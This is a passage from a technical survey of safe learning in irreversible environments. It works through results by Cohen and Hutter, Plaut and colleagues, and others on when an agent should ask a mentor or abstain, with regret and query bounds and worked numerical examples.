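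Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of models, provided it is countable. The list can include every environment that a computer program could simulate, so the assumption that it contains the true one is fairly harmless. Their agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.

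To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

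Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a first fire in the building. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the first fire and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before a fire fit this model as well as they fit the true one, so the agent cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the fire or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognize it within certain limits on computing time and memory.

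The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the model with the fatal fire. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring this bound down to 1 percent. The designers would not know w, and the theorem does not limit how many queries such an agent makes in a given time. It also offers no protection against an event that the mentor has already caused once.

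Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute their agent's beliefs except for very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues make this a general criticism of the Bayesian approach, which needs a list of models that contains the truth or something close to it, and a practical way to update their probabilities. A short list makes updating easy but is unlikely to contain the truth about a complicated environment.

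### Measuring the richness of an infinite class

If a braking distance can be any number in an interval, not just a whole number of decimeters, there are infinitely many hypotheses and the bound |H| − 1 is useless. Learning theory has better measures of how rich a policy class is. The two most important are the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and the Littlestone dimension, which both apply to choices between two actions.

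A class of policies shatters a set of states if, for every way of assigning one of the two actions to each state, some policy in the class makes that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Thresholds can shatter one state, since some drivers brake at 20 meters and others do not. They can't shatter two, because no driver in the class brakes at 30 meters but drives on at 20. The class of thresholds therefore has a VC dimension of 1, even though it contains infinitely many policies.

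The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the environment can force on even the best learner in the following game. In each round, the environment shows a state, the learner predicts the action, and the environment declares the prediction wrong. The environment may do this as long as at least one hypothesis fits everything it has declared so far. If the hypotheses are thresholds between 0 and 1, the environment first shows the state 1/2. Whatever the learner predicts, half of the interval remains possible, and the environment next shows the midpoint of that half. It can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With only 1,024 thresholds, the game ends after 10 rounds, so no method can guarantee fewer mistakes than majority voting.

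In practice, states seldom come from an opponent who knows exactly where the agent is uncertain, but they don't come independently from one fixed distribution either. Assuming that states are σ-smooth is a compromise. The distribution may change at every step in response to everything that has happened, but it may not concentrate too much probability on a small set of states. Plaut and colleagues call a distribution D σ-smooth if D(X) ≤ U(X)/σ for every set of states X, where U is the uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region that makes up 1 percent of all states can never receive more than 10 percent of the probability.

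This limit stops the halving game. After 10 rounds, the learner is unsure only about states in an interval of length 1/1,024. With σ = 0.1, the next state falls in that interval with a probability of at most about 1 percent, and each further round halves that maximum.

| How the states arise | What the policy class needs | Do thresholds on an interval qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | Finite VC dimension | Yes |
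| Shifting σ-smooth distributions | Finite VC dimension | Yes |
| Any sequence, even an adversary's | Finite Littlestone dimension | No |

A learner that meets the condition in its row can achieve sublinear regret, but it may still need many queries to avoid every mistake. For example, the class in which exactly one of 1,024 states is dangerous has a Littlestone dimension of 1, but an agent that must never be wrong may need 1,023 queries.

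Smoothness is also a stronger assumption than it may seem. If a car on a 100-meter road rolls toward a wall at 10 centimeters per step, its next position is nearly certain to fall within a particular 10-centimeter stretch. That stretch is 0.1 percent of the road, so σ can be at most about 0.001. The definition then gives no protection for roughly the first 10 rounds of halving. A designer who relies on smoothness should check how predictable the next state is from the last one, not only how varied the states are over a whole day.

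### Abstaining when some states are adversarial

Another way to relax the worst case is to draw ordinary states independently from a fixed distribution and let an adversary insert any number of others. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model with out-of-distribution inputs in mind. The learner never finds out which states the adversary inserted. It may predict or abstain at each step, and it sees the correct answer afterward either way. Its errors are wrong predictions on any state and abstentions on ordinary states.

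*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current guarantees. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary states, it can compute how likely the surviving hypotheses are to shatter one, two or more fresh draws from it. For a single draw, this is the probability that an ordinary state falls in the disagreement region. The method combines these probabilities into one score that measures the remaining uncertainty. When a state arrives, the learner computes the score each possible answer would leave. If the score would stay high under both answers, the learner abstains, which rarely happens on ordinary states. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave the higher score, so that a mistake reduces the score by a constant factor.

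The learner therefore guesses at a disagreement when a wrong guess would teach it a lot, and otherwise abstains. For a class with VC dimension 1, such as thresholds, and a run of a million steps, it makes at most 48 mistakes and on average at most two needless abstentions, however many states the adversary inserts. This is excellent by ordinary standards, but 48 mistakes are far too many if any of them could be irreparable. The designer can lower a setting to get fewer mistakes and more abstentions, but lowering it enough to guarantee no mistakes pushes the limit on needless abstentions above the number of steps.

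A learner that doesn't know the distribution faces a harder problem. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that its combined errors can grow at least as fast as √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Their construction divides the run into about √T blocks of equal length. The ordinary states all lie in one block, but the learner can't tell which. Each time it abstains, it has about a 1/√T chance of abstaining on an ordinary state. Each time it predicts, it has a similar chance of being wrong, because one rare state in each block has the opposite label from the rest. What it learns in one block doesn't help it in the next, so its expected errors over T steps are on the order of √T whatever it does.

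Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution, as long as the adversary fixes the inserted states in advance. They also extended the lower bound by showing that, for a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner into at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions. Blanchard and his coauthors have since closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, existing guarantees that don't assume a known distribution still require a class with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

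The case α = 0 matters most for catastrophes. In that case, either the learner's expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at least 1/32, however long the run is, or the learner abstains needlessly on at least half of all steps on average. An agent that sees the right answer only when it asks has less information than this learner, so the same limit applies to it. Disagreement alone therefore can't guarantee, for every class of finite VC dimension, that the expected number of mistakes goes to zero with few queries. To reach subconstant regret in such a case, an agent needs a further assumption, either about how the states arise or about how much harm each mistake can do.

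### When the truth is not on the list

These guarantees all assume realizability, meaning that the true policy is in the class. Li and colleagues state that the learner's predictions may be inaccurate otherwise. This is dangerous for an agent that relies on disagreement, because it gets no warning when the assumption fails.

Suppose the driver brakes at 20 meters on a dry road and at 40 meters on ice. Each of the designer's hypotheses contains only a single braking distance, and all the training takes place in summer. The agent narrows the distance to 20 meters, deletes every other hypothesis, and stops asking. In winter, it approaches an obstacle 30 meters away on an icy road. Its one remaining hypothesis predicts driving on, and no other hypothesis remains that could disagree with it. Even a thermometer reading the agent has never seen before would not help, because no hypothesis uses temperature.

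An agent can sometimes discover that its hypothesis class is wrong. If the driver brakes at 30 meters on ice and drives on at 25 meters on a dry road, no single braking distance fits both answers, so the version space becomes empty and the enumeration algorithm establishes that the truth lies outside the class. But the agent must receive both answers, and after a summer of training it no longer asks the driver. In the abstention models, the correct answer arrives after every step, so the agent would find out from its first mistake on ice, which may be too late.

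The agent could also query at random, even when all hypotheses agree. If it does this on 1 percent of steps, it will act alone in an average of 99 icy situations before it first asks in one. Random checks can reveal a systematic error that does little harm each time, but they don't protect against an error that is irreparable the first time.

A more direct remedy is to enlarge the class, which can take few extra queries if the designer has a few specific alternatives in mind. Li and his coauthors describe running several KWIK learners together, one for each candidate class, and querying when any learner returns "I don't know" or when two predictions disagree. In their example, the output is either the distance from an unknown point on a line or a linear function of the position. After two answers, each learner has a formula, and one predicts 3 for the next input while the other predicts 5/3.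 The third query shows which class is right. In general, the total number of queries is at most the sum of what the separate learners need, plus one less than the number of classes. A designer who suspects that ice matters can add hypotheses with a separate braking distance for icy roads and need few extra queries.

Limiting the hypotheses doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought of. A class that allowed for everything would contain every possible policy. The surviving hypotheses would then disagree in every state where the agent had not already asked, so the agent would be back to memorizing answers. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by including every computable environment but giving most of them very little probability, though nobody can run the resulting agent.

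In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh posed the open problem of adapting KWIK to cases where the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. There has been some progress on the related abstention model, including Heinzler's 2025 results for the version without realizability, which Edelman and Goel cite. However, a learner in that version can hope to do only about as well as the best hypothesis in its class, and on the icy road even the best single braking distance may be dangerous. A distance check would catch this case if the encoding included temperature, because the agent would have no earlier example near the icy state.

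## Setting the rule for asking: distance to the nearest relevant example

An agent that asks for help only when its hypotheses disagree can drive onto the icy road without asking. An agent that relies on distance alone may lose a little at every step it takes by itself, and over a long run those losses add up. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Plaut et al., ICML 2025) combines the two approaches. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent acts on the prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby state; otherwise it asks the mentor.

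*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* (Plaut et al., Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) shows that many learning algorithms can supply the guess, and extends the guarantee to agents that have to earn reward.

### The rule, step by step

In its more general form, the rule works like this:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. A default learner, which knows the policy class, proposes an action.
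3. The agent searches its stored examples for states where the mentor took that same action, and finds the one nearest to s.
4. If that state is farther away than the familiarity threshold ε, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores it, with the state, as a new example.
5. If that state is within ε, the agent takes the proposed action.

If the agent has no example of the proposed action, it treats the distance as infinite and asks. It therefore always asks at the first step, which is enough to solve the Heaven or Hell problem.

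The default learner also needs answers from the mentor to train on. At every step, whether or not the situation is familiar, the agent gives the learner the mentor's answer with probability k/T, asking the mentor first if it hasn't already. Over T steps, the learner gets k answers on average.

Suppose the state is the distance to an obstacle ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver has braked at 0.20 and driven on at 0.26, and the car is now at 0.22. Braking distances of 0.21 and 0.24 both fit the driver's answers, so an agent that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree would ask here. Under the new rule, what happens depends on the proposal and the threshold:

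| Proposal | Nearest example of that action | Distance | Result if ε = 0.05 | Result if ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.26 | 0.04 | Go | Ask |
| Brake | 0.20 | 0.02 | Brake | Brake |

If the proposal is "go", the nearest example of any kind is still the one at 0.20, only 0.02 away, but the driver braked there. Local generalization limits what the agent loses by repeating the driver's action, so that example makes braking fairly safe at 0.22 but provides no evidence about going. An agent that looked only at distances and ignored the actions would count 0.22 as familiar and drive on under either threshold. The relevant example is the one at 0.26, which guarantees that going is at most 0.04 × L worse than what the driver would do.

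### A default learner that votes

For two actions and a policy class of finite VC dimension d, Plaut and colleagues specify one complete default learner. It first replaces the class, which may be infinite, with a finite set of policies called a cover. Every policy in the class differs from some policy in the cover on at most a fraction 1/T of states, measured by the baseline distribution. A cover needs at most (41T)^d policies.

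The stand-ins then vote. They all start with equal weight, and the learner proposes each action with a probability equal to the share of weight behind it. If the stand-ins voting "go" at 0.22 hold 70 percent of the weight, the learner proposes "go" with probability 0.7. If the mentor answers "brake", the learner multiplies the weight of each stand-in that was wrong by 1/e, or about 0.37, and rescales the total to 1, which lowers the share behind "go" to 46 percent.

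The enumeration algorithm would have deleted the policies that gave wrong answers. Doing so here could delete the stand-in for the mentor's true policy, which the learner must keep even though it can be wrong in a few states.

Only the lessons chosen by coin flip change the weights. The coin flip doesn't depend on the state, so these lessons are a random sample of the whole run. The agent may get many other answers in unfamiliar states, but using them would bias the learner's estimate of how often it errs.

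Oddly, if the state is familiar and the coin leads to a query, the algorithm as written has the agent take the proposed action even when the mentor's answer contradicts it. A designer would surely have the agent follow the mentor instead. The guarantee would still hold, since doing what the mentor does adds no regret at that step.

For tasks with more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues run a separate yes-or-no learner for each action, which predicts whether the mentor would take it. If all the learners are right, exactly one answers yes. In the version they spell out in the ICML paper, the agent asks the mentor if any learner would ask or if none answers yes. The upper bounds on regret and on the number of queries both grow in proportion to the number of actions.

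### Why the regret is a product

Let R be a limit on the expected number of steps at which the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. At any step, one of three things happens:

- The proposal matches the mentor's action. The agent then does what the mentor would do, whether or not it asks, and loses nothing.
- The proposal is wrong and has no example within ε. The agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and again loses nothing.
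- The proposal is wrong but has an example within ε. The agent acts on it and loses at most L × ε.

Only the last case adds regret. The threshold limits that regret to L × ε each time, and the case happens at most R times on average, so the total regret is at most L × ε × R. R is small because of the policy class. This bound is the main part of Theorem 5 in the journal paper.

Regret here is the sum of the extra risks the agent takes compared with the mentor's action in the same states. The extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run is at most this sum. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a lemma about two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. If each number in the first list is at least as large as its partner in the second, the products of the lists differ by no more than their sums do. If the regret is 0.02, the agent's chance of getting through the run without catastrophe is at most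 2 percentage points lower than if it took the mentor's actions in those states.

The journal paper and the ICML slides instead compare the logarithms of the two chances. This is a stricter standard when the mentor is reckless. If the mentor's actions lead to survival one time in a million and the agent's one time in a billion, the difference in probability is negligible, but the agent's actions are a thousand times less likely to lead to survival. The limit on the logarithmic regret is L × ε × R divided by the smallest payoff that any action can have, so unlike the limit on summed risk, it gives no guarantee if some action is certain to be fatal.

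### Counting the queries

The queries come from three sources. The first is the coin, which accounts for k queries on average. The second is unfamiliar states where the proposal is wrong. There are at most R of these on average, because R limits all wrong proposals. The third is unfamiliar states where the proposal is right. Bounding their number requires a packing argument, which limits how many points can fit into a space if they must stay a certain distance apart.

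Any two states where the learner rightly proposed braking but the agent asked anyway must be more than ε apart. Otherwise, by the time the agent reached the later one, it would already have had an example of braking within ε and would not have asked. With ε = 0.01, at most 100 such states fit into an interval of length 1. The same holds for "go", so the two actions together produce at most 200 of these queries, however long the run. In n dimensions, the limit for each action is proportional to (D/ε)^n, where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets.

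As Plaut and colleagues point out, the states where the agent asks because they are unfamiliar do not all lie more than ε apart, although the argument would be simpler if they did. Take the car at 0.22, with ε = 0.03 and the proposal "go". The agent asks. If the driver says "brake", the agent stores a braking example only 0.02 from the one at 0.20, but this query already counts toward R because the proposal was wrong. If the driver says "go", the new example is 0.04 from the nearest other example of going, so the spacing holds.

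### Choosing k and the threshold

More lessons make the learner err less often, and a smaller threshold makes each error cheaper, but both cost queries. If the policy class has dimension d, the number of wrong proposals is at most proportional to

(T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ),

where σ measures how spread out the states are. Here d is the VC dimension if the states are σ-smooth. If an adversary may choose the states, d is the Littlestone dimension and the term 1/σ disappears.

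Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1, these are T^(3/4) and T^(−1/2). Theorem 6 then limits the two quantities that matter, up to constant factors:

- total regret: L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)
- queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n), where D^n stands for its expected value

The exponent in the first line is negative, so total regret goes to zero as T grows. The exponent in the second is less than 1, so the share of steps with a query goes to zero too.

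The following table shows Theorem 5 with numbers for one dimension and two actions, using L = 1, d = 1 and a range of states of length 1. All unspecified constants are 1, and the term 1/σ is left out.

| | T = 10^4 | T = 10^8 | T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons for the learner (k) | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Familiarity threshold (ε) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Wrong proposals, at most | 69 | 1,382 | 20,723 |
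| Total regret, at most | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Queries from the packing argument, at most | 200 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Share of steps with a query | 13% | 1% | 0.1% |

The limit on wrong proposals rises from 69 to more than 20,000, yet the total regret falls. The agent still makes errors on longer runs, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than their number grows, because the threshold shrinks by a factor of 100 from each column to the next while the number of wrong proposals grows by a factor of 15 to 20.

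The first column also shows why the agent needs both assumptions. With the policy class alone, each of the 69 wrong proposals could be fatal. With the distance check alone, the agent might lose 0.01 at nearly every step, for a total of almost 100 over 10,000 steps. Avoiding this would require a threshold well below 1/10,000, and the packing argument would then no longer rule out a query at every step.

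Most queries in this example come from the coin, so an operator would see the agent ask mostly at random moments rather than in response to unfamiliar states. The coin accounts for about 79 percent of queries in the first column and more than 99 percent in the last.

The real limits are looser than those in the table. With the constants from the proof for the voting learner, and states drawn exactly from the baseline distribution (σ = 1), the three regret figures become about 2, 0.35 and 0.05. A regret of 2 guarantees nothing, since no probability can fall by more than 1. If the next state is as predictable as in the example of the car rolling toward a wall, with σ around 0.001, the first figure rises to about 18 and the second to about 0.5, while the last barely changes. An agent that makes one decision per second needs three years to reach 10^8 steps and about 32,000 years to reach 10^12.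 The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that safety and independence are compatible in the long run, since it doesn't certify any particular deployment.

### From ordinary prediction to irreversible environments

Plaut and colleagues prove their result through three reductions. A reduction turns any solution to one problem into a solution to another, so a better algorithm for the easier problem improves the guarantee for the harder one.

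The easiest problem is ordinary online prediction, where the learner sees the correct answer after every step and no error is irreparable. The first reduction takes a learner built for that setting and shows it only the k answers the coin selects. If the learner makes about 7 errors on 1,000 steps chosen at random from 10,000, it makes about 70 on all 10,000. In general, it makes T/k times as many errors over all T steps as the original learner would make in k steps.

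This multiplication is tolerable only because the original learner makes so few errors. Standard online learners have a regret of about √T, which after multiplication would be at least √T for any choice of k, so ε would have to shrink faster than 1/√T to bring the total regret to zero. In two or more dimensions, the packing argument's bound on the number of queries would then exceed T. Assuming that the mentor's policy is in the class avoids this problem by lowering the original learner's errors from about √T to about d log T.

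The second reduction adds the distance check, which turns a learner that errs seldom into an agent that avoids catastrophe.

The third concerns environments where the agent's actions determine which states follow and it must also earn reward. Regret now compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. By Theorem 8, an agent whose regret is at most r in the catastrophe problem has a regret of at most (T + 1) × r in the new one, without any modification to the agent.

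The theorem may seem too good, because a parked car avoids every crash and never gets anywhere. But the agent's guarantee covers all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization at once, and the proof exploits this freedom:

1. Pick any set of states, such as "a mile down the road", and define the payoff of an action as the probability that the next state is in that set. If local generalization holds for the transitions, this is a legitimate payoff function. The guarantee applies to it, and a parked car would fail.
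2. The agent's wrong actions can therefore lower the probability of reaching the set by at most r in total. The same is true of every set, and the proof may even choose a different set at each step.
3. At any moment, then, the probabilities of where the agent is and where the mentor would be differ by at most r for every set of states.
4. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in position costs at most r per step, or T × r over the run.

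The agent also loses reward when it takes a wrong action in its current state. If rewards satisfy local generalization too, this adds at most r, which is why the factor is T + 1. If they don't, the agent may lose a full unit of reward for each wrong action, but it takes at most R of them on average. In the last column of the table, that is 20,723 units out of a trillion.

Each wrong action creates at most an L × ε chance that the two runs diverge, after which the agent may lose all the remaining reward. With R wrong actions, the chance that the runs ever diverge is at most L × ε × R. For T = 10^12 in the table, this is about 2 percent, so the agent loses at most about 2 percent of the possible reward on average. When the runs do diverge, it may lose nearly all of it.

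Theorem 10 combines the three reductions. Regret and the number of queries each grow at most as fast as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so the average of each per step approaches zero as T grows. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states.

### How the ICML bounds differ

The ICML paper uses a different learner, a version of a standard voting method called Hedge, and different settings. In the 2024 preprint, Plaut and colleagues obtain a total regret that shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and a number of queries that grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. In one dimension the two papers compare as follows:

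| | Total regret | Queries | Share of steps with a query, T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML paper (preprint) | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | about 1% |
| Journal paper | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) | about 0.1% |

The earlier agent is safer. It also asks more often, because the limit on errors for its version of Hedge grows with 1/p², where p is the probability of a lesson at each step. That limit holds even if no policy in the class matches the mentor perfectly. The journal paper assumes that one does, and its limit grows only with 1/p. At one lesson per hundred steps, 1/p² is 10,000 and 1/p is 100.

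A designer can combine the earlier threshold with the later learner. In one dimension, setting ε = T^(−2/3) and k = T^(2/3) in Theorem 5 gives a total regret of about T^(−1/3) and about T^(2/3) queries. The regret matches the ICML paper's, and the number of queries is lower than in either paper. Under the assumptions of the worked run, T = 10^12 gives a regret of 0.002 and queries on 0.03 percent of steps.

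### What the agent must be given

The agent doesn't need L, σ or the payoffs, but it does need, among other things, the policy class in a form that lets it construct a cover. In the σ-smooth case, it must also know the baseline distribution, because that determines which policies count as close. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that constructing the cover takes a lot of computation and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. For a run of 10,000 steps and a policy class of VC dimension 3, their upper bound on the cover's size is about 7 × 10^16 policies.

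If the class doesn't contain the mentor's policy, R no longer limits the number of errors, but the agent still loses at most L × ε per error. On the icy road, a distance check that takes temperature into account makes the agent ask. But the agent's learner has no hypothesis that involves ice, so it may keep proposing to drive on throughout the winter, and the agent will keep asking.

The agent also needs exact distances from the current state to its stored examples of the proposed action. If it overestimates a distance, it may query unnecessarily, but if it underestimates one, it may rely on an example beyond the threshold and lose more than L × ε.

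The state has to contain everything that the mentor's choice depends on. Suppose the driver sometimes brakes because of a cyclist in the mirror, but the car has no rear camera. The driver will then give different answers in situations that the car registers as the same state. No policy in the class can match both answers, and the distance check will treat the state as familiar for either action. A mentor who answers inconsistently, for example because of fatigue, causes the same problem.

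Finally, the agent must know the length of the run, T, because it determines both k and ε. Plaut and colleagues note that standard methods can remove this requirement: the agent plans for a short run and, whenever it reaches the end, starts again with twice the length. This works when the goal is a low average loss, but not when the goal is subconstant regret, because the total still includes the risk from the first short period. In an irreversible environment, an early error may also reduce the agent's reward at every later step. A designer who doesn't know how long the agent will run should set k and ε for a long horizon from the start and accept more queries.

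## Checking which assumptions can be removed

The positive theorem needs smooth payoffs, a limited policy class and a mentor, any of which may be hard to supply. Plaut and colleagues prove in the ICML paper that neither smoothness nor a limited class is enough without the other. An agent can do without the mentor if it has a safe action to fall back on, but its guarantee is weaker.

### Smooth payoffs without a limited policy class

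Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely, and there are two actions. Plaut and colleagues cut this interval into f sections of equal length. Before the run, a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action is perfectly safe, with a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, but its payoff falls with slope L to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

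The mentor always takes the right action and so never causes a catastrophe. Local generalization also holds, because a wrong action is less safe than the right one by L times the distance to the nearest edge of the section, and any state where the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge. But both actions are equally safe at every edge, so the right action can switch there or stay the same, and an answer in one section gives no information about the right action in the next.

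Let the agent act for T = 10^8 steps and make 10^4 queries, with 10^6 sections and L = 1:

1. The agent can ask in at most 10,000 sections, which is 1 percent of them. In the rest it has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong.
2. A wrong action costs at most 1/(2 × 10^6), or 0.0000005. Averaged over a section, it costs half of that.
3. About 50 million wrong actions at 0.00000025 each add up to 12.5.
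4. The chance of surviving the whole run is therefore near e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

The risk at each step is less than one in a million, but the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The number of sections can't be too small or too large. The next table covers the same run and the same 10,000 queries.

| Sections | Share where the agent can ask | Most that a wrong action costs | Expected losses, added up | Chance of survival |
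|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.00005 | 0 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.000025 | 312 | practically 0 |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.0000005 | 12.4 | 0.0004% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.000000005 | 0.125 | 88% |

With 10,000 sections, the agent can learn everything by asking once in each. It knows almost nothing with 100 million, but its mistakes then do too little harm to matter much. The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of (queries × T), which is 1 million here. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, this value is eventually far above the number of queries and far below T. The formal proof has looser constants than the calculation above, so for a run of this size it shows only that the chance of survival is below about 46 percent. That bound also goes to zero as T grows.

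Asking more often does not solve the problem. An agent that makes a million queries would do well with a million sections, but with 10 million sections it would survive only about a third of the time. Knowing L and the complete list of future states in advance does not help either, because the agent lacks information about the mentor's choices.

The theorem also covers agents whose queries are limited only on average. Suppose an agent makes an average of 10,000 queries per run. If its designer cuts it off at 1 million, the cutoff takes effect in at most 1 percent of runs, so the chance of catastrophe rises by at most one percentage point. In general, any agent that succeeds with a limit on its average number of queries would also succeed with a suitable fixed limit, and the theorem rules out success with a fixed limit.

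None of this contradicts the positive theorem. The mentor may follow any pattern of actions across the million sections, so the policy class has a VC dimension of 1 million, and this number grows with T. Smoothness alone doesn't rule out mentors who switch between two actions a million times as a measurement rises from 0 to 1. Such mentors are rare in practice, but a proof needs an assumption that excludes them.

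### A weaker limit on the mentor

That assumption can be quite modest when the state is a single number. In an appendix, Plaut and colleagues assume only that the mentor's action changes a limited number of times along the line. Their agent, which doesn't need a list of policies, divides the line into intervals of length 1/g, asks the mentor once in each interval it enters, and repeats the answer there. After T/g steps in an interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half where it has no answer yet.

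For T = 10^8 and g = 10^6, the intervals start at a length of one millionth and split after 100 steps. The agent can act wrongly only in an interval that contains a change in the mentor's action. With L = 1, it makes at most 100 errors there with a loss of up to one millionth each, then at most 100 with up to half that loss, and so on. The total loss for each change is at most 0.0002.

If the mentor's policy consists of K stretches with one action each, the theorem limits total regret to 2LKT/g². For a threshold, K is 2, so the limit is 0.0004. On a line of length 1, the agent makes at most 5 million queries, or one in every 20 steps. The agent needs to know T, but not L or K. With a million stretches, as in the impossibility proof, the limit is 200, which is too high to guarantee anything.

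This result holds even if an adversary picks every state. The adversary can still use the halving game to force endless mistakes on thresholds, but each mistake must be closer to the threshold than the last, where local generalization makes it nearly harmless. The agent can therefore handle thresholds, which ordinary online learning cannot. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of every class with finite VC dimension when an adversary picks the states.

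### A limited policy class without smoothness

The next example keeps the limited class but drops local generalization. The mentor takes action 1 inside some interval and action 0 everywhere else, and the class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2. The states are again uniform and independent, which is the easiest case that σ-smoothness allows (σ = 1). The payoff is 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake is certain to cause a catastrophe.

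Plaut and colleagues again divide the line into sections and make one of them, chosen at random, the mentor's interval. With 1 million sections, 10,000 queries find the special section with a probability of at most 1 percent. About 100 of the 10^8 states fall inside it. An agent that has not found the section has two options:

- It can take action 0 wherever it has not asked. It is then wrong the first time a state falls in the special section.
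- It can try action 1 somewhere. It is then almost certainly in the wrong section, since at least 990,000 remain.

Either way, catastrophe follows in about 99 percent of runs, and this figure approaches 100 percent as T grows.

This problem is easy by ordinary standards, because an agent that always takes action 0 is wrong on only about one step in a million. With smooth payoffs and L = 1, each of its 100 mistakes would reduce the payoff by at most 0.0000005, for a total of at most 0.00005. The agent acts the same way with or without smooth payoffs, so smoothness alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from near certainty to at most 1 in 20,000.

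The theorem doesn't show that every limited class needs smoothness. If the mentor's policy is a threshold and the states are uniform and independent, an agent never makes a mistake if it asks whenever the thresholds consistent with earlier answers disagree about the current state. After t states, the agent needs to ask about the next one only if it lies closer to the threshold than every earlier state on its side. The probability of this is at most 2/(t + 1), so the expected number of queries in 10^8 steps is at most about 38. A short interval is harder to find because it can lie entirely between the states where the agent has asked. A designer who can't defend smoothness should therefore check whether the policy class allows such small exceptions, since finite VC dimension alone doesn't exclude them.

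Plaut and colleagues expect that a designer who drops local generalization will need another assumption in its place. They mention Bayesian inference as one possibility.

### Acting without a mentor

An agent may have to behave safely before a mentor is available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar states. At each step it sees a state, encoded as a point in n dimensions, and either follows this policy or abstains.

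In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent chooses whether to act or abstain in each state. It earns 0 if it abstains, while acting earns it at most 1 but can lose it any amount. The agent sees the reward with some random noise if it acts and learns nothing if it abstains. The states are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and a state's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for acting is Lipschitz continuous and that it is positive at the origin, where a state is fully familiar. Regret compares the agent with one that always makes the better choice between acting and abstaining, and the aim is sublinear regret.

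The first of Liaw and Plaut's two impossibility theorems concerns agents that explore without regard to distance. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 minus L times the distance from the origin. An agent that acts on its first step, whatever the state, has an expected loss of at least L times the average distance, minus 1. The average distance is infinite for some distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. Each tenfold range of distances is about ten times less likely than the one before it, but the losses are about ten times larger, so each range adds about the same amount to the average loss, without limit. Expected regret is then infinite after a single step. Liaw and Plaut note that the result also applies to agents that act with a fixed probability, or that first abstain for a fixed number of steps. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every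 action, so the theorem applies to them too.

### The trusted region

The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut acts only within a trusted region around the origin:

1. Set the radius of the region to ln T, and divide the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a state lies outside the region, abstain.
3. If it lies inside, look at the average reward from earlier actions in the same cube. Add a margin for noise and another for the variation that Lipschitz continuity allows within the cube.
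4. If the result is still negative, acting there is almost certainly harmful, so abstain in this cube from now on. Otherwise act, and update the average.

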